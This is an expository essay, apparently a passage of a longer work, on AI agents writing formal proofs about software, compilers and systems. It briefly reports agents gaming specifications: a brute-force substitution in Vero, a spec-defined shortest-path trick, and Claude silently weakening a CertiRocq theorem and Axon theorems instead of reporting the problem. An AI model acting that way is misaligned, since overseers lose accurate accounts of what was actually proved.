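Within these limits, the attempted proofs uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026). In one, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that fuzzers hardly ever try. A third depended on the order in which a program used its open files. The bugs also included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let a program bypass a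 restriction on loading files.

Claude fixed bugs before doing the proofs, so some of the theorems do not apply to the versions people had already installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The 239 include only the successes, so they do not give a success rate. Anthropic expects the cost to fall as models improve and later projects reuse parts of these proofs.

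Zellic and V12, two security companies, are extending the same approach to the software most people run. They began in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a Lean proof about runs of a program on x86, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. They used glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas Anthropic and Theorem used musl, which is much simpler. Before a plain C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version of glibc that the proof covers and 14 in musl.

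Leip lists the proof's assumptions with unusual care. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, Linux must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem still holds if the program crashes while glibc is starting up, as long as the program does nothing forbidden before then. These conditions all concern the program's surroundings, and an engineer explaining why a program works would probably never mention them.

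### Models that AI writes by reading the code

Many programs are written in languages that have no semantics or translator, and building either takes expertise. An agent can instead read the code and write its own model of it. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated GitHub workflow in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human work. On three codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's flight software.

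Boris Cherny's similar experiment on the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus object to reading more into these fixes. The fixes and the objection both make sense, because a bug report and a proof depend on the model in different ways.

When an agent models a function and fails to prove a property of it, the failure usually points to a particular input for which the model gives the wrong answer. Somebody can then run the real code on that input. If the code also gives the wrong answer, the bug is real, however crude the model was. If the code gives the right answer, the model was wrong, and only some time has been lost.

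When the proof succeeds, there is no input to try. The theorem applies to the code only if the code behaves like the model in every way that matters, which nobody has proved. The agent may have used numbers without a limit, the same mistake as in the `midpoint` model, and then the proof hides the bug it should have exposed. The agent may also have relied on a function's name and comments instead of what the function does. Proving many theorems doesn't protect against this, because all 1,200 could depend on the same mistake.

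Such a proof can still justify more confidence, as a careful review does. An agent writing a model has to account for every branch it includes, and doing so exposes many bugs. But the kernel's check adds certainty only to the reasoning that follows from the model, and for short functions that reasoning was rarely the weak part.

Testing can narrow the gap between a model and the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that lets users check which language model produced a reply. Two programs perform the check, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++. The team proved that the Lean program accepts only what its security theorem covers. They then compared the two programs on test cases, and the programs always agreed. Anthropic still does not promise that the published paper, the Lean definitions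 and the running code describe the same system, and it provides a visual tool to help people compare them by hand.

Category Labs (2026) develops software for the Monad blockchain. In July 2025 its engineers spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that, in a model of the network's rules, any accepted transaction can pay its fees when it runs. The company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof. It has since used AI to write proofs about the C++ code itself. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the company's finding that AI models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when they had to construct a proof.

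An agent can also write a model of the old program that runs in its place. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a compression library written in C, as a Lean program that passed zlib's tests. It also proved that decompressing any compressed data gives back the original, provided that the result fits within the size limit. Because the Lean program itself runs, there is no separate model to get wrong. But the theorem does not cover the C version, which is on billions of devices, and the Lean version needs supporting software of its own. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a memory error in that supporting software.

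The methods leave people with different things to trust, beyond the proof assistant and the specification.

| Method | What the theorem is about | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reads the code and writes a model | the AI's model | the match between model and code, the compiler, the operating system, the processor |
| A tool translates the source | the translated source | the translator, any hand-written definitions, the compiler, the operating system, the processor |
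| People write the program in a proof assistant | that program | the extractor or compiler, the supporting software, the operating system, the processor |
| A semantics defines the machine code | the exact file that runs | the semantics, the model of the operating system, the processor |

### Fetzer's objection

The processor appears in every row. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that this is unavoidable. His argument, unlike De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's main one, would hold even if everybody had read the proof and found it perfect.

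A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises, so the conclusion is only as secure as they are. Premises about an abstract machine are true by definition, as when `addi` adds a constant on the machine defined in the Lean code above. For a physical processor, "`addi` adds a constant" is a claim about what voltages in silicon will cause. Only observation can support that claim, and no finite number of observations can establish it for every future run. Fetzer concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform, was "not even a theoretical possibility".

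Fetzer's paper angered many specialists. Ten of them, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, wrote to the journal that he had attacked a parody of their field. They knew that their proofs were about mathematical descriptions and depended on assumptions about compilers and hardware, and they denied promising more. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic to him in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They argued that researchers might understand these limits, but outsiders had come to believe that a proof could guarantee much more.

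This dispute soon had legal consequences in the case of Viper, a British microprocessor that Ministry of Defence researchers had designed for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised a mathematical proof of its design. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof work, warned in 1989 that the proof related descriptions of the chip to each other and did not cover the physical device. Charter Technologies, which had licensed Viper, sued the ministry in 1991 over the claims about the proof, but went out of business before a court decided the case.

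The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in 1989 that the gap between a model and the thing it describes exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about an idealised bridge, and the calculation is still useful. This is the best answer to Fetzer, because it accepts his argument and denies only that the problem is unique to software. The gap can still cause harm. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits a processor's guesses about which instructions come next and reads secrets from small differences in timing. The `Machine` structure above has no clock or cache, so we cannot use it to state, let alone prove, that a program is safe from Spectre.

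Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, makes a practical version of Fetzer's point in Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026). Proofs do not protect against failing hardware or users' mistakes. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found flaws in the code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his company's experience is consistent with the argument. Tests run on the real machine, so they can expose a false premise that all the proofs rely on.

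How much the objection matters depends on the evidence for each premise. Processors execute billions of additions a second in millions of devices, and people would soon notice a chip that added wrongly. That evidence applies to the infusion pump's software as it does to every other program on the same chip, but there is no such record for the pump's motor.

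## Proving a whole program

Aria proved every lemma in the core of Iris, but Iris's developers had already worked out which lemmas to prove. Someone verifying a new program has only the code and the specification, and must find the facts that connect them. Many of these facts are invariants, which every function has to preserve, as in seL4.

### Finding the invariant

Suppose a bank ledger has two accounts. Alice starts with 100 and Bob with nothing, and each can pay the other any amount they have. Alice can therefore never hold more than 100. This Lean file proves it:

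```lean
inductive Reachable : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | start : Reachable 100 0
  | payBob (a b x : Nat) : Reachable (a + x) b → Reachable a (b + x)
  | payAlice (a b x : Nat) : Reachable a (b + x) → Reachable (a + x) b

theorem total (a b : Nat) (h : Reachable a b) : a + b = 100 := by
  induction h <;> omega

theorem alice_limit (a b : Nat) (h : Reachable a b) : a ≤ 100 := by
  have := total a b h
  omega
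```

`Reachable a b` means that some series of payments leaves Alice with `a` and Bob with `b`. A proof by induction shows that the claim holds for the starting balances and that each kind of payment preserves it.

We prove `total` first because induction on `a ≤ 100` alone fails when Bob pays Alice. The proof may assume only that Alice had at most 100 before the payment, which allows a state in which Alice has 100 and Bob has 50. A payment from Bob would then take Alice over the limit. The ledger can never reach that state, but `a ≤ 100` is too weak to rule it out. Induction works on the stronger claim that the two balances always add up to 100, because each payment adds to one account what it takes from the other. Alice's limit follows from this claim.

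Now suppose the bank starts charging Bob a fee that is paid out of the ledger. Alice's limit still holds, but its proof no longer works because the total can fall below 100. Somebody has to weaken the invariant to "at most 100" and then repair every other proof that relied on the exact total, including proofs about code that nobody changed.

Some invariants are easier to prove because they are already strong enough for induction to work. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of 32-bit RISC-V. The agent took 30 minutes, and nobody intervened after supplying the requirements. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, including proofs that no instruction can make register 0 read as anything but zero. The agent could prove this one instruction at a time, and an `addi` that could write to register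 0 would have failed the check. A second run used Dafny, a language that hands its proofs to an automatic solver, and did not finish in the same time. Fang and Xiong suspect that Rocq helped by displaying the unproved goal, whereas Dafny's solver just timed out.

### Vero's 43 repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, built from 43 real projects translated into Lean, 30 of them from Python and the rest from Dafny, Rocq and Verus, a verification tool for Rust. They include data structures, cryptography and blockchain contracts. The curators set the data types, the signatures of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove that they met every specification. In a second version of the test, the curators supplied the functions and the agent wrote only the proofs. A project counted as complete only if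 the agent proved all its specifications, since any unproved one could hide a bug.

| Agent | Specifications proved | Repositories completed | Repositories completed when given the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 87.3% | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 65.0% | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.5% | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.0% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 at medium effort proved more specifications than Opus but completed a quarter as many repositories. Newer models would probably do better, so the totals are less informative than which specifications the agents failed to prove.

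In ten repositories, no agent proved every specification in either version. One of them, a blockchain savings contract called piggybank, has 23 specifications, and every agent proved the same 17. Each of those 17, such as the rule that only the owner may break open the piggybank, concerns a single call to the contract. The other six concern every state that the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires an invariant, as Alice's limit does, and no agent found one.

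Agents did find invariants for another contract, which keeps a running summary of deposits. One of its specifications requires that adding a batch of deposits has the same result as adding them one at a time. Direct induction fails, so GPT-5.5 instead proved five facts together, including that the contract's state stays valid and that the new deposits follow the old ones in order. It completed all 79 specifications for this contract, using 99 lemmas of its own and about 6,000 lines of proof. In an earlier round of tests, it had left seven of the specifications unproved, all because it was missing the same lemma.

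In the 82 runs that completed a repository, lemmas the agents wrote typically made up more than 70% of the proof text, and 80 of those runs used at least one lemma to prove several specifications. Ye and colleagues also measured how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed in one of GPT-5.5's complete solutions. In the other runs, agents that wrote the code themselves proved 84% of the specifications that needed no extra lemma in that solution, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

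The agents failed in different ways. About a third of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved at its highest setting failed because the project did not compile, and the grader rejected another 14% for using forbidden shortcuts. Opus and Sonnet wrote no proof for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved, partly because they worked more slowly and ran out of time. When an agent has to write the code as well as the proofs, unfinished code can also stop the project from compiling. In a repository about Huffman coding, a compression method, Opus proved 116 of 127 specifications when it was given the code but none when it had to write the code itself, because it left three functions empty and nothing compiled.

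Agents also settled on their code early and rarely went back to it. In one run, Opus tried in 16 files to prove that its own version of a function agreed with the curators' version. It could have made the lemma trivial by copying the curators' definition.

When agents did choose code with the proof in mind, the result could be useless in practice. One repository implements the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The algorithm is fast, but proving that it finds the best assignment requires a complicated invariant. Three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the best. That program is easy to prove correct, and it met all 19 specifications. The specifications set no time limit, though, and the program is far too slow to use.

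One submission went further by defining its shortest-path function as whatever cost the specification accepts, which made the proofs trivial, and attaching a real algorithm for the computer to run instead. That algorithm gave the right answer on more than 20,000 test graphs, but the proofs did not cover it. The grader now bans the Lean feature that allowed this substitution.

The curators expected mistakes in their own work too, so they let agents submit proofs that a task was impossible. An agent could show that the supplied code broke its specifications, that no code could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another. During development, this exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, which the curators repaired before the final tests. In 17 cases they had left out a condition, and in 18 a definition had changed meaning in translation. One contradiction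 was in a decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification gave the character "=" a special meaning, while another required the decoder to reject every character between "9" and "A", a range that includes "=" in the standard character order. People had reviewed both specifications and missed the contradiction. This kind of audit cannot catch a specification that is wrong but possible to meet, such as CLEVER's definition of the median.

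Theorem Labs measured how much harder it is to prove several connected statements at once in lf-lean, its translation of a Rocq textbook into Lean. More than 90% of the 1,276 statements depend on earlier ones. When a model had to translate and verify a statement together with everything it depended on, each additional dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. When models could build on parts that had already passed the checker, they completed 1,237 statements without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and the remaining 33 were held up by them. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. A textbook suits this method because its authors have already arranged the material in small steps.

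### Compilers

A compiler is a large program with a short specification, which is that the compiled program must behave as the source program does. Many compilers begin by breaking a long expression into steps:

```text
source:   x = a + b * c

target:   t = b * c
          x = a + t
```

To prove this correct, we imagine both programs running side by side and define when their states match. Here they match if both programs have reached corresponding points and `a`, `b`, `c` and `x` have the same values in both. The extra variable `t` can have any value. We then prove that whenever the source takes a step from a matching pair of states, the target can take one or more steps and reach a matching state again:

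```text
source:   S1 ───────────────→ S2
           │ match             │ match
target:   T1 ──→ ... ──→ ──→  T2
```

By induction, the two programs then match throughout the run and end with the same values. Computer scientists call this a forward simulation. The match is an invariant, and the translation of every construct in the language has to preserve it. The match can also be too weak. If the source program already has a variable called `t`, the first line of the target overwrites it, so the match must also require that the source program doesn't use the compiler's new names.

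#### CertiRocq

CertiRocq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language, and one of its stages names intermediate results in the way just shown. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, proved that stage correct. Human experts had taken several months to verify a closely related stage. An attempt to prove this stage by hand had ended after about 1,200 lines.

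Claude first tried to finish the abandoned proof and kept repeating similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then told it to start again and follow the completed proof of the related stage. It produced 7,783 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided it in ordinary language and wrote no proofs, apart from correcting two tactics near the end.

Claude's first version of the correctness theorem was too weak because it did not allow for code that runs after the translated expression. The code for the addition runs after the code for `b * c`, so the induction needs a theorem that holds whatever code follows. Claude corrected the statement once Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.

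Claude also weakened another statement. The earlier proof had handled programs that run for ever by showing that compilation never reduces the number of steps. The new stage can reduce it, and Claude found an example in which three steps become two. Instead of reporting the problem, it removed the bound on steps from the theorem. The change was discovered during the proof of the top-level theorem. The finished result covered only programs that terminate, but *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that AI later extended it to programs that run for ever, and that GPT-5.4 was considerably more effective at that task.

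#### Axon

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Rinard supervised Claude Code as it built a compiler from scratch. The compiler, Axon, translates a small language modelled on Fortran into ARM assembly. The project took 34 days and produced 38,188 lines of Lean, about 31,000 of them theorems and proofs.

Axon's design avoids many of the hardest proofs. Claude proved the basic translation correct for every program, but did not prove the optimisations, which make the output faster. Instead, each optimisation produces a certificate for every program it changes, stating which variables and points in the old and new programs correspond. A checker of about 1,000 lines examines the certificate, and the compiler discards the change if the checker finds a fault. For the optimisations, only the checker needs a proof, which is about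 4,500 lines long. Claude could therefore rewrite an optimisation in minutes without repairing any proofs. One early optimisation wrongly assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout. The checker rejected its output for loops where that was false and accepted it elsewhere.

The main theorem is that the source program can do anything the compiled program can do. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this, so Axon has a second theorem that every well-formed program compiles.

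The agent spent most of its time finding proofs, and it sometimes got stuck trying to prove something false. The solution was often to add a check elsewhere in the compiler that made the theorem true and easy to prove. When a proof became difficult, the agent tended to weaken the theorem, add an assumption or leave a `sorry`, and explain why this was acceptable, so Rinard had to push it to finish.

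The proofs exposed errors that tests could easily miss. For example, the compiler generated no code for copying a decimal number with one combination of storage locations. Tests found that Axon was using a processor register that macOS reserves. The proofs could have missed this error because the formal model describes the processor but not macOS's rules.

Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, later ran random tests on the compiler. Some tests ran short instruction sequences on a real machine and in the formal model, and compared the results. Most of the random inputs initially exposed a defect or made the checker reject an optimisation. A rejected optimisation only makes the compiled program slower. Agents then repaired every problem found and updated the affected proofs, and new random inputs exposed no more. The defects were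 in parts that no theorem covered, such as the machine model and the program that prints the assembly code.

#### Solidus and Basis

In July 2026, the crypto investment firm Paradigm announced Solidus, a compiler for Solidity, the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. So far only the back end exists. It translates an intermediate language called Yul into Ethereum's machine code. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* reports that the work took more than 1,700 hours of agent time and cost about $150,000. GPT-5.6 did most of the work, and no person read or wrote any of the code.

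The specification kept changing as the proof progressed, and people still decided which changes were acceptable. They also helped when the agents got stuck. A blockchain program can call other programs, and the agents had spent days trying to prove that the source and compiled versions agree in every state those other programs could be in. People suggested ignoring how the other programs work and assuming only that the same call gets the same answer in both versions. The resulting theorem was easier to prove, even though it is much stronger because it covers other programs of any kind.

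The Solidus theorem doesn't guarantee that every valid program compiles. Paradigm checks that with tests. The compiled programs are also almost three times as long as those from the standard compiler.

Basis tried to build a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run. It produced 93,000 lines of Lean in 14 days but did not finish all the proofs.

| Project | Translation | Effort | Not proved |
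|---|---|---|---|
| CertiRocq stage | nested expressions to named steps | about 96 hours, 7,783 lines of Rocq | programs that run for ever (added later) |
| Axon | Fortran-like language to ARM assembly | 34 days, 38,188 lines of Lean | the parser, the printer, the match between model and processor |
| Solidus back end | Yul to Ethereum machine code | over 1,700 agent hours | that every valid program compiles |
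| Basis | JavaScript to WebAssembly | 14 days, 93,000 lines of Lean | parts of the correctness argument |

### A garbage collector and Signal

A garbage collector frees memory that a running program no longer needs. It must never reclaim an object that the program can still reach, so its proof depends on invariants about all the pointers in memory. F* is another language for writing programs together with their proofs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the F* team, reports that agents wrote a verified collector for the programming language OCaml, with over 100,000 lines of proofs, and that the resulting C code can replace the standard collector in OCaml 4.14.0. Researchers had already verified a simpler OCaml collector in F*, so the agents may have had a design to follow. Agents also wrote a similarly long verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

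In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about code that implements the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's agents took four weeks to prove important security properties of this code. The protocol keeps changing its encryption keys during a conversation, so someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. New key exchanges can also protect later messages, unless the thief still has access to the device. These guarantees cover conversations of any length, so proving them takes invariants too.

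The proof connects the protocol to the compiled program for ARM processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million on the program's individual instructions. Researchers wrote the specifications with help from AI, and experts reviewed every one. To test whether the method could detect a real flaw, the team put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure.

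Users still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is about three times the length of seL4's C code. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations work as described, and it does not cover the rest of the Signal app. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* says that the company has not disclosed what the work cost, and that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work made the analysis faster.

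### Why some attempts succeeded

Better models clearly help, and so does more reasoning. In Vero, the same model completed 27 repositories instead of two when it was allowed to reason more. But how new the model was does not explain the compiler results. Opus 4.6 failed to prove a CertiRocq theorem, then proved it within days, once it had a finished proof to imitate and no longer had to build on an abandoned one. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes the result as mainly an adaptation of existing work. The agents on Solidus used newer models and still needed a person to suggest a different theorem.

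The choice of what to prove mattered at least as much. Axon's certificates removed the need to verify any optimisation, and its source language leaves out many features that would have made the proofs longer. JavaScript's official definition runs to hundreds of pages, and a project that verifies JavaScript can't choose a smaller language. This may partly explain why Basis's proofs remained unfinished, but one project isn't enough evidence to be sure.

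People contributed little text to these projects. The suggestion that rescued the Solidus proof and the correction to Claude's first CertiRocq theorem each fit in one sentence. Paradigm suspected that agents would be able to manage such a project alone by the end of 2026. GPT-5.5's proof about batches of deposits shows that agents can already find some of these ideas themselves.

When they can't, an engineer may be able to supply the missing idea. Suppose an agent tries to prove that the infusion pump's software never orders more than 100 doses between resets of the count. Induction fails because the claim allows a state in which the software has ordered 100 doses but the count is 60. The designer could rule this out by explaining that the software raises the count every time it orders a dose, so the two numbers are always equal. The agent can turn that explanation into an invariant and check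 it against every function in the program. If a maintenance routine orders doses without raising the count, the proof will fail at that routine, and the designer will learn that the explanation was wrong.

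## Joining proofs of parts into a theorem about a system

The infusion pump's control program runs on an operating system, and both run on a processor. The pump also reports each dose to a computer at the nurses' station. Even if four teams proved these four parts correct, the pump could still fail, because each proof makes assumptions about the other parts that may be false. Computer scientists mainly join such proofs with refinement chains, which connect the layers of one machine, and assume-guarantee reasoning, which connects parts that run side by side.

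### From the application down to the chip

A refinement chain repeats the step that seL4's developers took from specification to C code. We describe each layer by its traces, where a trace records everything the system exchanges with the outside world during one run. If each layer allows every trace of the layer below it, the proofs join:

```lean
def Refines {Trace : Type} (low high : Trace → Prop) : Prop :=
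  ∀ t, low t → high t

theorem chain {Trace : Type} {chip binary source spec : Trace → Prop}
    (h1 : Refines chip binary) (h2 : Refines binary source)
    (h3 : Refines source spec) : Refines chip spec :=
  fun t ht => h3 t (h2 t (h1 t ht))
```

Here `chip t` means that the chip can produce the trace `t`. The hard work is proving the three assumptions about the processor, the compiler and the program. Since `binary` occurs in both `h1` and `h2`, the processor team and the compiler team must use the same definition of machine code, or Lean will reject the combination. Only the chip and the specification appear in the conclusion, so once the proofs are joined, nobody has to trust the definitions in between.

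A chain of refinement proofs does not preserve every property of the specification. If the specification forbids something in every single trace, the chip never does it. But a chip that does nothing usually refines the specification too, so the chain may not prove that the chip does anything. The chip can also leak a secret, because if the specification allows either of two outputs, the chip may choose between them according to a secret key, and every trace is still allowed.

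The most complete chain of proofs built by hand is for a light switch that takes commands over a network. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, modelled the switch's application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor in Rocq as one mathematical object and proved that it works correctly. The top theorem restricts the inputs and outputs that the processor can exchange with its devices while running the application's machine code. Roughly, the processor may switch the lamp on or off only when it has received a command to do so. The theorem assumes that the physical chip matches its description in Rocq, and it does not cover the network card or the lamp.

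The system is deliberately small. It has one processor core, no interrupts and no operating system, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) point out in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Erbsen and colleagues considered the structure of the proof a key challenge because they wanted to be able to change one component without revisiting the others.

### When parts depend on each other

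Assume-guarantee reasoning lets a team prove one part correct without looking inside the others. In its simplest form, the rule is:

```text
if the network keeps its promise, the sender meets its requirement
the network keeps its promise
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
together, the sender meets its requirement
```

This is sound, but real parts often depend on each other in both directions. Suppose the pump's control program sends "start" only after the motor controller reports "ready", and the controller reports "ready" only after it receives "start". When a nurse switches the pump on, each part waits for the other for ever. If the controller eventually reports "ready", the program eventually sends "start", and the converse also holds. These two implications don't prove that both events happen, because "P implies Q" and "Q implies P" are both true when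 P and Q are both false.

The usual repair is to make each promise depend only on what the other part did earlier:

```lean
theorem both_always (program motor : Nat → Prop)
    (a : ∀ n, (∀ k < n, motor k) → program n)
    (b : ∀ n, (∀ k < n, program k) → motor n) :
    ∀ n, program n ∧ motor n := by
  intro n
  induction n using Nat.strongRecOn with
  | ind n ih =>
    exact ⟨a n fun k hk => (ih k hk).2, b n fun k hk => (ih k hk).1⟩
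```

`program n` means that the program keeps its promise at step `n`, and `motor n` means the same for the motor controller. Assumption `a` is that if the controller has kept its promise at every step before `n`, the program keeps its own at step `n`. Step 0 has no earlier steps, so each part must keep its promise there without relying on the other. By induction, both then keep their promises at every later step.

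This repair works for promises that a part can only break at a definite moment, such as never running the motor without a command. It does not work for "eventually sends 'start'", because a program that has not sent it yet may still do so later. To prove such a promise, somebody has to remove the circular dependency, for example by redesigning the controller to report "ready" without waiting. The Fermat team rebuilt its whole proof outside Prove2Me because of the same danger.

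### A sender and a network

Suppose the pump sends numbered dose reports to the nurses' station, and the station answers each one with "saved" or, if its disk is full, "not saved". The pump deletes saved reports and keeps the others to send again. The answers carry no numbers, so the pump relies on them arriving in the order it sent the reports.

```lean
def keep : List Nat → List Bool → List Nat
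  | _ :: rs, true :: ss  => keep rs ss
  | r :: rs, false :: ss => r :: keep rs ss
  | rs, _ => rs

theorem sender_ok (saved : Nat → Bool) (reports : List Nat) :
    keep reports (reports.map saved) = reports.filter (fun r => !saved r) := by
  induction reports with
  | nil => simp [keep]
  | cons r rs ih => cases h : saved r <;> simp [keep, List.filter_cons, h, ih]

def network (answers : List Bool) : List Bool := answers.reverse

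theorem network_ok (answers : List Bool) : (network answers).Perm answers :=
  List.reverse_perm answers

example : keep [1, 2] (network [true, false]) = [1] := rfl
```

`keep` pairs each report with its answer and keeps the reports whose answer is `false`. `sender_ok` shows that if the answers arrive in order, the pump keeps exactly the reports that the station did not save. `network_ok` shows that the network delivers every answer exactly once. This network delivers the newest answer first, which `network_ok` allows.

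Both theorems are correct, but the last line shows the system failing. The station saved report 1 but not report 2, and its answers arrived in reverse order. The pump therefore kept report 1 and deleted report 2, so no record of the second dose exists.

An engineer could easily miss this by reasoning that the sender works if the network is reliable, and that somebody has proved the network reliable, because "reliable" means something different in each claim. If the engineer tries to prove in Lean that the pump keeps the right reports when the answers pass through `network`, the proof cannot succeed. The designer can then number the answers or use a network that preserves their order.

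The check requires both proofs to be in one system with shared definitions, and often they are not. The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, CompCert's are in Rocq, and many newer projects use Lean or Verus. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes verification tools as fragmented and sets the goal of extending guarantees across languages and layers.

### The helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to protect a large existing system without verifying most of its code. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, researchers worked on a small quadcopter and then on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original helicopter in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. In February 2017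 the rebuilt helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

The quadcopter has a mission computer that handles the radio and camera, and a separate flight computer that controls the motors. The flight computer must receive only authenticated commands from the ground. The engineers ran the camera software, its drivers and the Wi-Fi link in a copy of Linux, inside a sealed-off compartment on seL4. Only a small cryptography component has the keys, and every command to the flight computer must pass through it. So even an attacker who controls all of Linux cannot send the flight computer a command of their own.

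In assume-guarantee terms, the design makes no assumptions about Linux, so nobody has to verify it. The argument depends on the isolation between components, which the seL4 proofs cover. These proofs include a theorem that no component can change data unless the access policy allows it. The CAmkES tool builds the system from a description of its components and generates proofs that the connecting code and initial set-up match that description.

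Other parts of the argument had no such proof. The engineers assumed that the cryptography component and its encryption were correct, and they excluded radio jamming. According to the article, the tools "do not yet provide an overall proof of system security". But Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding, which suggests that other companies could use the method without employing many proof experts. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run its drone mission software unmodified in a compartment on seL4, in a simulated surveillance flight by several aircraft.

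This approach suits requirements that one part of a system must not interfere with another. It could stop a hacked display from commanding the infusion pump's motor, but it could not show that the control program counts doses correctly.

### Concurrency, timing, failures and updates

When two processor cores share memory, each can change data that the other is using. Adding 1 to a counter usually takes three instructions: load the value, add 1 and store the result. If both cores load 5 before either stores, both store 6 and one increment is lost. Two cores that run 20 instructions each can interleave them in about 138 billion ways, too many for a person to check one by one.

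Separation logics such as Iris avoid this with ownership. A lock owns the counter while no core is using it, and a core that acquires the lock owns the counter until it releases the lock. The proof of each function can then treat its instructions as if they ran alone, as long as every other function follows the same rules. People have often restricted the system instead. The verified version of seL4, for example, runs on one core and handles interrupts at only a few points.

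Timing needs separate treatment because an ordinary trace records which events happen but not when. A pump that sounds its alarm an hour late could have the same trace as one that sounds it at once. Researchers have therefore proved what seL4's operations do and also calculated an upper limit on how long they can take.

Networks can lose messages, and a machine that waits for an answer cannot tell whether the other machine has crashed or is merely slow. Engineers often describe such systems in TLA+, a language for models of systems that change step by step. A TLA+ model has this form:

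```text
Init ∧ □[Next]_vars ∧ Fairness
```

`Init` describes the starting state. The middle part requires every step either to follow the rule `Next` or to change none of the model's variables. Allowing steps that change nothing makes it possible to combine models, because one part's variables can stay the same while another's change. `Fairness` typically requires that an action which stays possible eventually happens. Without it, the model allows a run in which the pump never sends its reports, so nobody could prove that they arrive. But fairness is also an assumption about the real network, and a cut cable would make it false.

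A hospital rarely updates every pump at once, so new pumps may have to communicate with a station that runs old software. Separate proofs for the old pump and station and for the new pump and station do not cover this combination.

### AI proofs about parts of systems

Most published work tests AI on one part of a system at a time. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 tasks from eight Rust systems that people have verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller that manages programs across many servers. In each task, an agent must prove one function correct. The file includes the specifications of all the functions that this function depends on, and Verus accepts them without proof. People have therefore already decided what each part can assume about the others.

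Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks. It did almost as well on the operating system, whose code was not public when the model was trained. Models finished 33 proofs that the system's developers had not finished. Of the 460 tasks whose original proofs used helper lemmas, Opus proved 92% when it was given the lemma statements and 87% when it had to devise its own lemmas.

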